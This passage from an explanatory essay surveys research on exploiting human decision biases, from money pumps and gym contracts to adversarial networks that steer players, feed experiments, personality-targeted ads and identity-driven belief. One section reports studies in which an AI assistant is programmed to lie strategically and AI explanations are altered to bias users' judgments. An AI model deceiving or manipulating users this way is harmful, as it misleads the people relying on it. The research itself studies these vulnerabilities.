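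The last assumption is that her preferences stay fixed. If after one round she notices what happened and decides she likes A best, the dealer makes only $3. The damage a money pump can do therefore depends on how many people have circular preferences and how quickly they learn.

### Do people have circular preferences?

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, set out to produce inconsistent preferences. He made five gambles, each with a slightly smaller prize and a slightly better chance of winning than the one before. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24, and gamble e paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Students saw each gamble's chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected some students to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better chance when comparing a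 with e.

He screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight whose first choices fitted this pattern, and had them choose between every pair 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight had circular preferences, if we count the option a student chose more than half the time as the one they preferred. One student picked the bigger prize in 75 to 85 percent of choices between neighbouring options, but picked e in 85 percent of choices between a and e. Most of the students said afterwards that people's preferences are and should be consistent, and some found it hard to believe that theirs had not been.

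The effect depended on the careful design of the gambles. When Tversky tested 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he doubled the gaps between the chances of winning. He didn't think the behaviour was necessarily irrational, because ignoring small differences saves effort and usually gives a good answer. This shortcut relies on the assumption that "the world is not designed to take advantage of our approximation methods", but Tversky had designed his experiment to take advantage of them.

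Later researchers questioned whether the students had circular preferences at all. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), imagine an academic who meets a student three times a week and always picks whichever place is closer to her last class. Because she teaches in a different building each day, over a term she chooses the alumni centre over the library two-thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two-thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two-thirds of the time. That looks circular, but on any given day her ranking is perfectly consistent. If all of a person's choices come from consistent rankings, however often the ranking changes, then for any three options

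$$P(\text{A over B}) + P(\text{B over C}) - P(\text{A over C}) \le 1$$

The academic's choices score exactly 1, so changing rankings can explain them. Someone who chose A over B and B over C each 90 percent of the time, but A over C only 70 percent of the time, would score 1.1, which changing rankings can't explain.

By this test, only one of Tversky's eight students departed from consistent rankings by more than chance would explain, and it wasn't the student who picked e over a so often. Regenwetter and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened, and again found only one such student. They note that a different statistical analysis, published in 2005, had favoured Tversky, but it left out changing rankings as a possible explanation. Birnbaum (2010) also found that very few people make the kind of circular choices Tversky was looking for.

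Stable circular preferences seem to be rare, even among people choosing between options designed to produce them. A trader might still make money from someone who keeps changing their mind about a bet they haven't played yet, but couldn't predict which swap that person would pay for next.

### Choosing one bet and pricing another higher

A different inconsistency is much more common. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets that were worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, while the long shot gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. Students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair, and later named the lowest price they would accept for each one. Of 173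 students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people pricing a bet start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds. This is a form of anchoring, and it inflates the price of long shots most.

The students in that experiment were not playing for money, so the two psychologists took the bets to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, report on 44 people, including seven dealers, who played with their own money against a professional dealer. When the odds favoured the players and they had chosen the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 81 percent of the time. The effect persisted despite real losses, which reached $82.75 for one player.

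Economists were sceptical. Grether and Plott (1979) designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* to discredit the psychologists' work, but kept finding the same reversals. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, later concluded that the main cause is the difference between the tasks of pricing a bet and choosing one, rather than circular preferences. Whatever the cause, a trader can run a money pump by asking for a price at one step and a choice at the next.

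### Running the pump on people

Lichtenstein tried this on one student in an interview that she and Slovic transcribed. The student had priced a long shot at 550 points and a safe bet at 400, but preferred to play the safe bet. She sold him the long shot for 550 points, swapped it for the safe bet, and bought the safe bet back for 401, which left him 149 points down. He said "I'm losing money" before the last trade, but he didn't know how to fix the inconsistency. He still thought that 550 points was a fair price for the long shot and that he would be happier playing the safe bet.

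The original study included interviews with 11 students who had reversed their preferences. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything.

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) ran the pump for real money in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*. Braga (2003) describes the procedure in *Preference Reversal*. People chose between six pairs of bets and priced them all, knowing that the experimenter could make any trade that fitted their answers. The experimenter then ran the pump once for each pair in which they had reversed. Someone who chose the safe bet but priced it at $3 and the long shot at $5 lost $2. When everyone repeated the tasks, the average number of reversals fell from 2.42 to 1.60 among people who had faced the pump, and from 1.89 to 1.68 among those who had not. The remaining reversals were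 also smaller, so each would have cost less.

In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) used a harsher version that repeatedly put people through the pump on the same pair of bets until their answers agreed. According to Braga, 29 of the 83 participants reversed on the first pair and stopped after an average of 1.7 rounds. Only five of those 29 reversed on the second pair, and none on the third. Others first reversed on a later pair, so 46 people lost money at some point, but hardly any did so on more than one pair.

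It is less clear what they had learned. Braga points out that the participants never got to play the bets, so they only had to make their answers match, whatever they preferred. But the lesson seems to carry over to other decisions. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) describes experiments by Todd Cherry and colleagues in which people who had faced a money pump became more consistent even about imaginary choices, such as how much they would pay for a chance to see a grizzly bear.

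People may not learn the same lesson from ordinary buying and selling. When Loomes and colleagues had people trade bets in repeated markets with no money pump, preference reversals did not fade. They note that outside the laboratory, people rarely meet an obvious money pump except in a confidence trick, and probably protect themselves with simple rules, such as ignoring unexpected offers on the doorstep. That rule would help against the roofer, even for someone with very inconsistent preferences.

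### Gym contracts and hotel minibars

The victim of a money pump loses money within minutes of the mistake and can see each step. Many real losses are harder to notice. In 2006 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier published a study of 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who chose a contract costing over $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid more than $17 a visit when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. They lost about $600 on average over the course of their membership.

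DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence is the main reason members lose money on monthly contracts. People expect to exercise more than they do, and to cancel promptly if they stop. Present bias makes both exercising and cancelling harder, because the effort comes today and the benefit later. Some people might choose a monthly contract to make themselves exercise, since each extra visit is then free, but that doesn't explain why members typically cancel more than two months after their last visit. The bill shows only the monthly fee, so members have to calculate the price per visit to discover the loss.

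Sellers can also hide part of the price. In 2006, Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson modelled markets in which some customers overlook the cost of extras, such as a hotel's minibar or a printer's ink. Suppose a room costs a hotel $100 to provide, and half the guests each buy extras that earn it $40 in profit. That averages $20 per guest, so competition pushes the advertised price down to $80. An honest rival could charge $100, sell extras at cost, and warn people about minibars. But a guest who heeds the warning does best to book the $80 room and avoid the minibar. The warning therefore helps the rival's competitor, so competition may not end the practice. The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how many guests overlook these costs.

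People do learn to avoid a charge when it is plain enough. In a study of credit card statements, Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, including Gabaix and Laibson, found that the fees people paid fell by 75 percent over their first four years with a card. People learned to avoid fees by paying them, but the effect faded by about 10 percent a month.

Together, these studies suggest that people correct an inconsistency when they repeatedly see it losing them money, but can go on losing money for months or years when the losses are delayed or hidden. The comparison is rough because gym members differ from volunteers in a betting experiment in many ways besides feedback. Still, it suggests that an attacker would gain more from a small monthly charge than from a money pump, and that making losses visible is a useful defence. In the United States, for example, a federal rule has required hotels and ticket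 sellers since May 2025 to include mandatory fees in their advertised prices.

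## Finding weaknesses by automated search

A dealer running a money pump has to know, or at least guess, that a customer's preferences are circular before he can plan his offers. trevor's post claimed that an attacker can skip this step by running enough trials. Several teams have tested versions of this idea on people, mostly in simple games played for pennies.

### Training one network to steer another

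In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to predict a player's next choice in a game from the choices and rewards so far, using records of 484 people. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first towards a choice they had picked. Finally, they ran the adversary on new people.

The adversary trained against the predicting network instead of volunteers because it needed hundreds of thousands of training steps. The network gave the researchers a copy to practise on, which people attacking a mind usually lack. It modelled players in general, but it could also track an individual. During a real game, the researchers fed it each choice the person made, and the adversary used the network's updated state to plan the next round.

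In the game, a player chooses between a left and a right square 100 times. After each choice, a smiling face means the player has won a cent and a sad face means they haven't. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether each square carries a reward, and the player never sees what the other square would have paid. If $a_t$ is the player's choice in round $t$, and $r_t$ is 1 when a square carries a reward and 0 when it doesn't, the adversary's task is

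$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{100} \mathbf{1}(a_t = \text{target})\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{100} r_t^{\text{target}} = \sum_{t=1}^{100} r_t^{\text{other}} = 25$$

The constraint prevents the adversary from simply rewarding people more for choosing the target. Both squares carry exactly 25 rewards, so a player has no reason in advance to prefer either. Yet the 157 people who played against the adversary chose the target 70 percent of the time on average, compared with a neutral 50 percent.

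The adversary did this by placing the other square's rewards where players wouldn't find them. In simulated games, it opened with a run of rewards on the target. Once the player settled there, it assigned rewards to the other square in rounds when the player was unlikely to choose it. It also put rewards on the target less often, because an occasional reward was enough to keep the player there and it needed to save some for later. If the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often again. Some simulated players would try the other square, find nothing and go straight back to the target, so the adversary put a reward on the other square in the next round.

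These players weren't necessarily reasoning badly, since in their own experience the target usually had produced rewards more often. The rewards were real, but they were a misleading sample.

The adversary's tactics depended on whom it had practised on. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained one to steer Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm that keeps an estimate $Q$ of what each option pays. After receiving a reward $r$, the algorithm moves the estimate for the chosen option part of the way towards it:

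$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the estimate moves. The adversary designed for Q-learners got them to choose the target 73.4 percent of the time, but succeeded only 58.1 percent of the time on the model of human choice. The adversary designed for humans also did poorly on Q-learners, at 55.2 percent. An attacker may therefore not need a theory of the mind, but would still need records of how the victim behaves.

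### More mistakes and misplaced trust

The same method also worked in two other games, though less impressively in one of them. In that game, players had to press the space bar when they saw, for example, an orange circle, and do nothing when they saw a blue triangle. Nine in ten of the 350 shapes were circles. The adversary could only change the order of the shapes, and it had no information about how each player was doing. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more triangles towards the end, when people make more mistakes, but spread them out, presumably because a cluster would have put players on their guard. About two extra errors in 350 is a small effect, and the adversary couldn't use the errors to bring about a particular outcome.

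The other game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units of money and can send some to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee chooses how much to return. People played the investor, and the adversary played the trustee. When the researchers trained it to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously in early rounds, especially to cautious investors, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

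Swindlers have used this trick for centuries, and it works because trusting someone who has repaid you is usually sensible. The search rediscovered this exploit without being given a description of it. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a trustee to make both players' earnings as equal as possible. It built up trust in the same way, then used its repayments to even out the totals.

### The choice engineering competition

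The game with two squares came from Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, who announced a competition to find the best way of steering players. They wanted to compare "choice architects", who rely on psychological principles, with "choice engineers", who use mathematical models. Entrants could submit a static schedule, which fixed all the rewards in advance, or a dynamic program that responded to each player's choices. The number of possible static schedules is

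$$\binom{100}{25}^2 \approx 6 \times 10^{46}$$

Nobody could test more than a sliver of these on people, so entrants needed either a model to search with or a good idea.

In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, the success of a tuned reward schedule depended heavily on having the right model of the learner. Against a simulated Q-learner, a static schedule tuned to Q-learning drew 64 percent of choices to the target. A simple schedule that put all the target's rewards first and the other option's last drew 55 percent, and a schedule tuned to the wrong model drew 53 percent.

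The organisers then tested the academic teams' entries on more than 3,000 people recruited online. They gradually dropped the worst entries and assigned more players to the rest, a method from research on multi-armed bandits. The contest was therefore itself a small version of the search trevor described.

Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the winning schedule used CATIE, a model Ori Plonsky had designed with Ido Erev, and beat others based on Q-learning or intuition. The name stands for contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration, the four tendencies the model combines.

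That result seems to apply only to the static schedules. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that the best entry overall was a dynamic program based on a psychological hunch. In *Behind RaCaS*, Haran Shani-Narkiss recounts that he and Oren Amsalem, then doctoral students, asked colleagues to try their early schedules. The colleagues kept saying they had worked out the logic, so the two students guessed that people enjoy finding a pattern and will stay with an option to keep the pattern going.

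Their program, RaCaS, first rewarded every second click on the target, then every third, fourth and fifth. If the player tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they had committed to the target again. Players chose the target 69.8 percent of the time, more than under any other entry. Even among static schedules, the advantage of formal models is doubtful. Shani-Narkiss reports that the pair's best intuitive schedule reached about 64 percent, not significantly different from the result of the winning static schedule.

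Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary had reached 70 percent in the same game. The comparison is rough because the players were different, but an extensive automated search seems to have done no better than two students with a good idea. Both Wylie's and trevor's ways of finding exploits work in this game.

The exploits didn't cost the players much money. RaCaS players collected about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have got by clicking at random. Those who split their choices fairly evenly collected 28, compared with 24.6 for everyone else, a difference worth about three cents.

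### When the attacker controls less

A program that steers players in this game has advantages that few attackers have elsewhere. It sets every reward, and the player has no other source of information and no prior reason to prefer one square over another. Two experiments have tried similar methods without some of these advantages.

In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students answered trivia questions with an AI assistant. In each round, the students divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted, and the team scored the points given to anyone who was right. The assistant answered 75 percent of the first ten questions correctly. For the next fifteen, a program decided when the assistant should lie. The assistant lied by agreeing with the team's strongest player when that player was wrong.

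Scores fell significantly when the program planned its lies using a neural network trained on how people allocated trust ($p < 0.01$), but the fall was not significant when it used a simple psychological model of trust ($p = 0.12$). The teams soon gave less weight to the assistant's answers, however. Musaffar and colleagues think the attack would be largely ineffective in the real world, where an attacker often can't find out immediately who was right.

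In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin gave their program even less control. Participants made judgements such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. An AI model recommended an answer and showed how much each fact about the person had contributed to the recommendation. Li and Yin modelled how people responded, then altered the explanations, but not the recommendations, to try to make people judge that men earned more than $50,000 and women did not.

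People's errors became significantly more unequal between men and women. The method also produced significant bias on at least one measure in two of the three other tasks, including one in which people predicted whether Black and white defendants would reoffend. Participants rated the altered explanations as no less useful or trustworthy than the originals. These results are more worrying than those from the game, because participants had real information and their decisions resembled ones that matter. But they were judging strangers, and their only stake was a small bonus for accuracy.

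It is hard to say how such effects would carry over to ordinary life. Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Choice Architecture Interventions*, conclude that researchers can't reliably predict whether a nudge will work, do nothing or backfire in a given setting. An attacker who can run new tests in each setting, as online platforms can, doesn't need to predict this.

### Do platforms already do this?

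In *What worries me about AI*, the AI researcher François Chollet argues that algorithms which both choose what people see and measure how they respond could gain "full control" of them by exploiting vulnerabilities that "never get patched". Schneier, in *The Coming AI Hackers*, also expects people to use AI systems to hack us, though he admits this may be "a bit of hyperbole".

Platforms test on a huge scale, and their tests can find things nobody expected. In 2012 an engineer at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, tested a small change to how advertising headlines appeared, an idea managers had ignored for months, and it raised revenue by 12 percent. But Ron Kohavi, who ran Microsoft's testing programme, reported that only about a third of the ideas the company tested improved what they were supposed to improve.

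A search can also only select for what it can measure, and small effects on rare events take a lot of people to detect. To compare two versions of a page reliably, an experimenter needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p\,(1-p)}{d^2}$$

people per version, where $p$ is the average share who respond and $d$ is the difference between the versions. Detecting a rise in clicks from 1 percent to 1.1 percent takes about 170,000 people per version. Detecting a rise in purchases from 10 to 15 per 100,000 takes about 800,000. A large platform can manage either, but most fraudsters can't. And nobody can run such a test on one person, who doesn't produce nearly enough clicks, so a platform has to combine that person's record with patterns learned from others, much as Dezfouli and colleagues did. Votes are harder still, because the ballot is secret.

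In late 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one. Over three months, these users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change significantly. The algorithms had been good at holding attention, which the companies measure constantly.

Other experiments have found some effect on feelings and opinions. In 2014 Facebook researchers reported that users wrote about one fewer positive word in every thousand after the researchers hid some cheerful posts from their feeds. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the feeds of about 1,250 users of X before the 2024 American election to show them more or fewer hostile partisan posts. Ten days of this moved users' feelings about the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. When Germain Gauthier and colleagues switched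 X users from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one, the users' views on some political questions became more conservative. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, perhaps because people kept following the accounts it had introduced them to.

None of these feeds came from a search for whatever changes opinions most. They show how much opinion shifts as a side effect, or when researchers alter one kind of post, and a deliberate search might find larger effects. Facebook's largest political experiment suggests that even small effects can add up. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, the company showed about 60 million Americans a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who had already voted. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among them than among people who saw no message. In a group that large, this is a lot of voters, but the message did not tell them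 whom to vote for.

### Personality targeting and Cambridge Analytica

A platform that knows a lot about each person might persuade more people by tailoring its messages to them. Sandra Matz and colleagues tested this in three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached over 3.5 million people, in a study published in 2017. They used the pages people had liked to guess traits such as whether they were extraverted or introverted, then showed them a matching or mismatched advert. One advert for introverts read "Beauty doesn't have to shout". Matching produced up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases.

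The 50 percent figure comes from a campaign for a beauty retailer that reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. If the matched and mismatched groups were about the same size, matching raised purchases from roughly 10 to 15 per 100,000 people. This is a large relative gain for an advertiser, but more than 99.9 percent of the people who saw matched ads still bought nothing.

Even that gain is uncertain. In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson pointed out that the researchers had not randomly assigned people to adverts. Facebook's software selects who in an audience sees each advert, favouring people likely to respond. The extraverts who saw the advert for extraverts may therefore have differed from those who saw the one for introverts, which could explain some of the apparent effect of matching. Matz and colleagues replied that this was very unlikely to explain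 the pattern they found across campaigns. But Facebook's automated search for responsive users had made it hard to measure the effect of the adverts themselves, and only random assignment could settle the question.

Cambridge Analytica claimed to do something similar with voters, using data from as many as 87 million Facebook profiles. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, concluded in 2020 that the firm had mostly used well-known methods and widely available technology, and that its predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data had not gone into building the models. Some of the firm's own staff had doubted its public claims. The regulator also found that the firm had no significant involvement in the Brexit referendum. The US Federal Trade Commission ruled in 2019 that the firm had deceived Facebook users to get their data.

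These findings confirm that the firm mishandled personal data and give good reason to doubt its boasts. Neither regulator tried to measure how many votes the firm changed, and there is still no good evidence that it found the kind of exploit Wylie described. Chatbots that write a new argument for each person might target people more effectively, but they work by persuasion and don't need a personality profile.

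### How severe are the exploits that search has found?

Averages hide large differences between people. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small neural networks to people's choices in the two-square game and the game with circles and triangles. They classed 36 percent of people as resistant to the adversary. How someone responded to rewards beforehand predicted much of their susceptibility ($r = -0.60$). The resistant people had been close to indifferent between the options. An attacker could use such predictions to choose victims.

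| | Rewards in the two-square game | Algorithmic feeds | Personality-matched adverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does it work? | People choose the target 70 percent of the time, where chance is 50 | Reliably for average time spent, weakly for opinions | About 15 purchases per 100,000 people instead of 10, if the effect is real |
| Can the attacker choose the outcome? | Yes, between two squares | Mostly what the platform can measure | Yes, but hardly anyone does it |
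| How many people does it work on? | Most, though about a third resist | Unknown, since the effects are averages | Very few of those who see the advert |
| Does the target notice? | Untested | They see the posts but not what the algorithm left out | They see the advert but not why they got it |
| How long does it last? | Untested after the game ends | As long as they use the feed, and sometimes longer | Usually one purchase |
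| How hard is it to repair? | Easy, by trying the other square more often | Easy if the platform offers a chronological feed | Easy for the platform, which controls the targeting |

George and colleagues also propose a way to detect such attacks. An auditor would fit a small network to each user's record of choices and rewards, and flag anyone whose responses had drifted outside the normal range. In the experiments, the adversary had changed how people responded to failure, so that an unrewarded choice no longer made them less likely to pick the same option again. The method might work on a gambling app, where the rewards are clear and frequent. It would be harder to use on a social media feed, where it isn't obvious what counts as a reward. The auditor would also need detailed records that usually only the platform has.

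## Beliefs tied to identity

Most of the exploits described so far work best on people who don't much care about the question, such as which square to click, which pension fund to join or which omelette looks more like a cat. People do care about their religion and politics. That may make those beliefs harder to change, but an outsider may also be able to use that attachment to influence the people who hold them.

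A belief is tied to identity if losing it would threaten a person's sense of self or standing in a group, however sure they are and however good their evidence is. An engineer may be certain from her calculations that a bridge can carry ten lorries, yet change her mind in an afternoon if a colleague finds a mistake in them. Her neighbour may know almost nothing about his party's tax plan, but if he stopped believing in it, things would be awkward with the friends he canvasses with every weekend.

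### "Keep Your Identity Small"

In *Keep Your Identity Small* (2009), the programmer and investor Paul Graham concluded that people can't argue fruitfully about anything that has become part of their identity. He used this to explain why online threads about religion turn into fights, whereas threads about JavaScript or baking usually don't. He rejected the explanation that nobody can be proved wrong about religion or politics because the questions have no definite answers, since people also fight about political questions that do have them, such as what a policy will cost. Which topics cause fights also depends on who is talking, so people will probably quarrel about a battle their own countries fought in, but nobody takes sides over one in the Bronze Age.

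He advised letting as few things as possible into one's identity, because "the more labels you have for yourself, the dumber they make you". He thought calling oneself a scientist might be an exception, because that label commits a person only to following the evidence.

Graham offers no evidence beyond his experience of forums, and his theory is hard to test as he states it. If an argument about pickup trucks goes badly, he can say that somebody's identity was involved, and if it goes well, that nobody's was. To test the theory, a researcher would have to measure whether the topic was part of anyone's identity before the argument started.

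Readers on rationality forums have since amended the advice. *Keep Your Identity Fluid*, a LessWrong post, points to a distinction between "prickly" (solid) and "gooey" (flexible) identities, each with its advantages. Others have argued that people defend an identity because they depend on it. Someone who has preached for forty years gets their income, friends and self-respect from the church, so telling them to drop the label is useless unless they can get those things elsewhere.

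### Why a false belief can pay

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, had a more testable theory, which he called identity-protective cognition. Kahan, Peters and colleagues explain in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017) that an ordinary person suffers almost no consequences from being wrong about something like climate change, because one person's votes and purchases are too small to affect the outcome. But someone who gives an answer their own group considers wrong can lose friends, trust and even work.

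In a hypothetical case, if a bad policy would cost a man $10,000 over his lifetime, and his opinion has a one in ten million chance of deciding whether it passes, mistakenly supporting it costs him a tenth of a cent on average. Losing a single friend would harm him far more. Everyone in the country may be worse off when everyone reasons this way, but no one can fix this by changing only their own mind.

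Kahan and colleagues stress that few factual beliefs come to signal membership in a group. Americans don't divide along party lines, for example, over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections. The theory also doesn't require people to think much about politics. Kahan writes on the website of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, that he doubts many people define themselves by an ideology. He treats political outlook as a rough guide to the groups they belong to.

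The argument above explains why people might say what their group says, but not whether they believe it. In earlier experiments, partisan bias often shrank when researchers paid people for accurate answers, which gave some support to the idea that people were not sincere. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, suspected that those experiments had used claims people could already judge. They showed 1,344 liberals and conservatives 20 politically sensitive statements, and belief in the unfamiliar false ones persisted even when accuracy was rewarded, so at least some of these beliefs seem sincere.

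### The skin cream and the handgun ban

Kahan and colleagues tested the theory by giving people a table like this one, from an imaginary trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Only 75 percent of the people who used the cream got better (223 out of 298), compared with 84 percent of those who didn't (107 out of 128). The cream looks good at first glance because 223 is the biggest number in the table. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the cream worked. For the remaining participants, the rows were cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns, and the columns were whether crime had gone up or down.

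The 1,111 participants, all American adults, also took a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Overall, 59 percent misread the table. Among those who scored in about the top tenth, 75 percent correctly read the table about the skin cream, but only 57 percent correctly read the one about the handgun ban.

On the handgun question, people did better when the correct answer suited their politics. Kahan and colleagues estimated this advantage at 25 percentage points for people with low numeracy and 45 for people with high numeracy. Their explanation was that the wrong answer looks right to everyone at first glance. People who like that answer stop there, while those who dislike it look harder and, if they are good with numbers, find the right one.

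If this were true, intelligence would not protect people from the influence of identity on their beliefs, and might make that influence stronger. But the estimate of 20 extra points had a margin of error of ±16 points, so the result needed to be replicated.

### What happened when others repeated it

In 2021 Emil Persson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 3,000 people, after publishing their analysis plan. They found no general tendency for numerate people to be more partisan. By 2023 one independent team had reproduced the effect in Australia, six had failed to find it, and three, including Persson's, had mixed results. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, by one of the six teams that failed to find the effect, reports that Democrats and Republicans read tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns about equally well.

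Kahan and Peters replied that some of the failures came from small samples that didn't represent typical Americans. For *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (2023), Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand therefore asked a member of the original team to approve their sample before they began. They tested 2,355 people on five topics, using the original numbers.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better, and their advantage was the same whether or not the correct answer suited their politics. On handgun control, a correct answer that suited their politics helped people with below-average numeracy more (about 19 points) than the rest (about 2 points), though chance could explain the difference.

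The evidence therefore supports the simpler claim that people favour their own side, but gives little support to the claim that clever people are more biased. The 9-point gap is larger than the effects of most nudges, but it comes from a problem so hard that most people get it wrong.

### The same facts, different starting points

Even that gap might have little to do with protecting an identity. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the usual experiments can't separate the effect of wanting to stay loyal from the effect of what people already believed. Democrats and Republicans have spent years reading different things. Someone who has read twenty articles saying that gun bans reduce crime has a fair reason to recheck a table that appears to show the opposite, suspecting a mistake.

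Trust in sources can have the same effect. Two women might both think that a handgun ban is equally likely to raise or lower crime, and have no stake in the answer. A newspaper then reports that bans raise crime. Let's say an honest newspaper gets such things right 90 percent of the time, and a partisan one would print this story whatever the truth. A reader who thinks the newspaper is honest with probability $t$ should multiply her odds that bans raise crime by

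$$\frac{0.9\,t + (1-t)}{0.1\,t + (1-t)}$$

If one woman puts $t$ at 0.9, she multiplies her odds by about 4.8 and becomes 83 percent sure that bans raise crime. If the other puts it at 0.2, she multiplies hers by about 1.2 and becomes 54 percent sure. Neither has reasoned badly, but at least one is wrong about the newspaper.

People do seem to treat political sources somewhat like this. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* reports two studies in which sources were more persuasive when their claims went against their own political leaning. A similar calculation predicted which way people changed their minds, though not always how much.

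Stagnaro and colleagues asked people for their opinions before showing them the table. Adjusting for those opinions shrank the political gap only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, so prior beliefs may not explain the whole gap. However, a few survey answers are a crude measure of everything someone has read about gun control.

*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) found more support for the objection. Among its 1,000 participants, politics only weakly predicted whether someone thought gun control reduced crime ($r = 0.24$). When Yu and Opfer used people's actual opinions instead of their politics, numerate people did favour answers they already agreed with. But they also did this with the skin cream, where their opinion wouldn't put their friendships at risk. This analysis was unplanned, so it also needs repeating.

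If people disagree because they trust different sources, an attacker should be able to change their minds by forging a report from a source they trust. But if they are protecting their place in a group, the forgery will do little until the group changes its mind as well.

### Do corrections backfire?

In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published experiments in which correcting a false belief seemed to strengthen it. Students read a news story that suggested Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Some versions added that an official report had found no such weapons. Conservatives who read the correction were more likely to believe Iraq had had the weapons than conservatives who didn't. In a second experiment, this backfire effect appeared only among conservatives who called Iraq the country's most important issue.

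In five experiments with more than 10,000 people, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested 52 issues for a backfire effect, in which people defend a belief so strongly that evidence against it makes them believe it more. They did not find one. Corrections generally made people's beliefs more accurate, including on issues that divide the political parties.

*Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024) points out that an issue can dominate the news without mattering much to a particular person. The earlier studies may therefore have missed the effect if it occurs only with beliefs people really care about. Velez and Liu asked participants to describe the issue that mattered most to them, then had the language model GPT-3 write arguments against each person's position.

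Neither short, neutral arguments nor full paragraphs of polite disagreement hardened people's views, and in some of these tests people became a little less extreme or less certain. Insulting arguments did harden people's views in both experiments that used them, although in one experiment the effect appeared on only one of the two measures. A troublemaker could presumably entrench people by posing as one of their opponents and abusing them, but this would not move them to a new position.

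Evidence can change beliefs tied to identity. Conversations with chatbots, for example, have weakened some people's belief in conspiracy theories. But people may accept a fact without changing their other views. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood showed people corrections of Donald Trump's claims about crime and unemployment. His supporters' beliefs became more accurate, but they liked him as much as before.

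### Party cues

An outsider could also use a person's identity, without changing it, to shift their other views. In a 2003 study, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave liberal and conservative students a made-up welfare policy that paid a family with one child either about $800 a month or only $250. Without any other information, liberals preferred the generous version and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen said which party supported the policy, students mostly backed whatever their own party backed, even if this meant liberals supporting the strict version. They denied that the party had influenced them, but thought it would influence other people.

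Cohen had invented the policies, so the students knew nothing else about them. People know more about real issues. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand ran an experiment on 24 issues with 4,531 Americans, who saw arguments for one side, the opposing view of their own party's leader (Trump or Joe Biden), both, or neither. The leader's view often moved people more than the arguments did. But the arguments persuaded people about as much when shown with the leader's opposing view as when shown alone, as Velez and Liu also note. People seemed to add the two influences together.

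Leaders can move their followers toward either side of an issue. Donald Trump had made both liberal and conservative statements on the same issues, so Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope quoted one or the other to survey respondents. Strong Republicans and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to go along with him either way.

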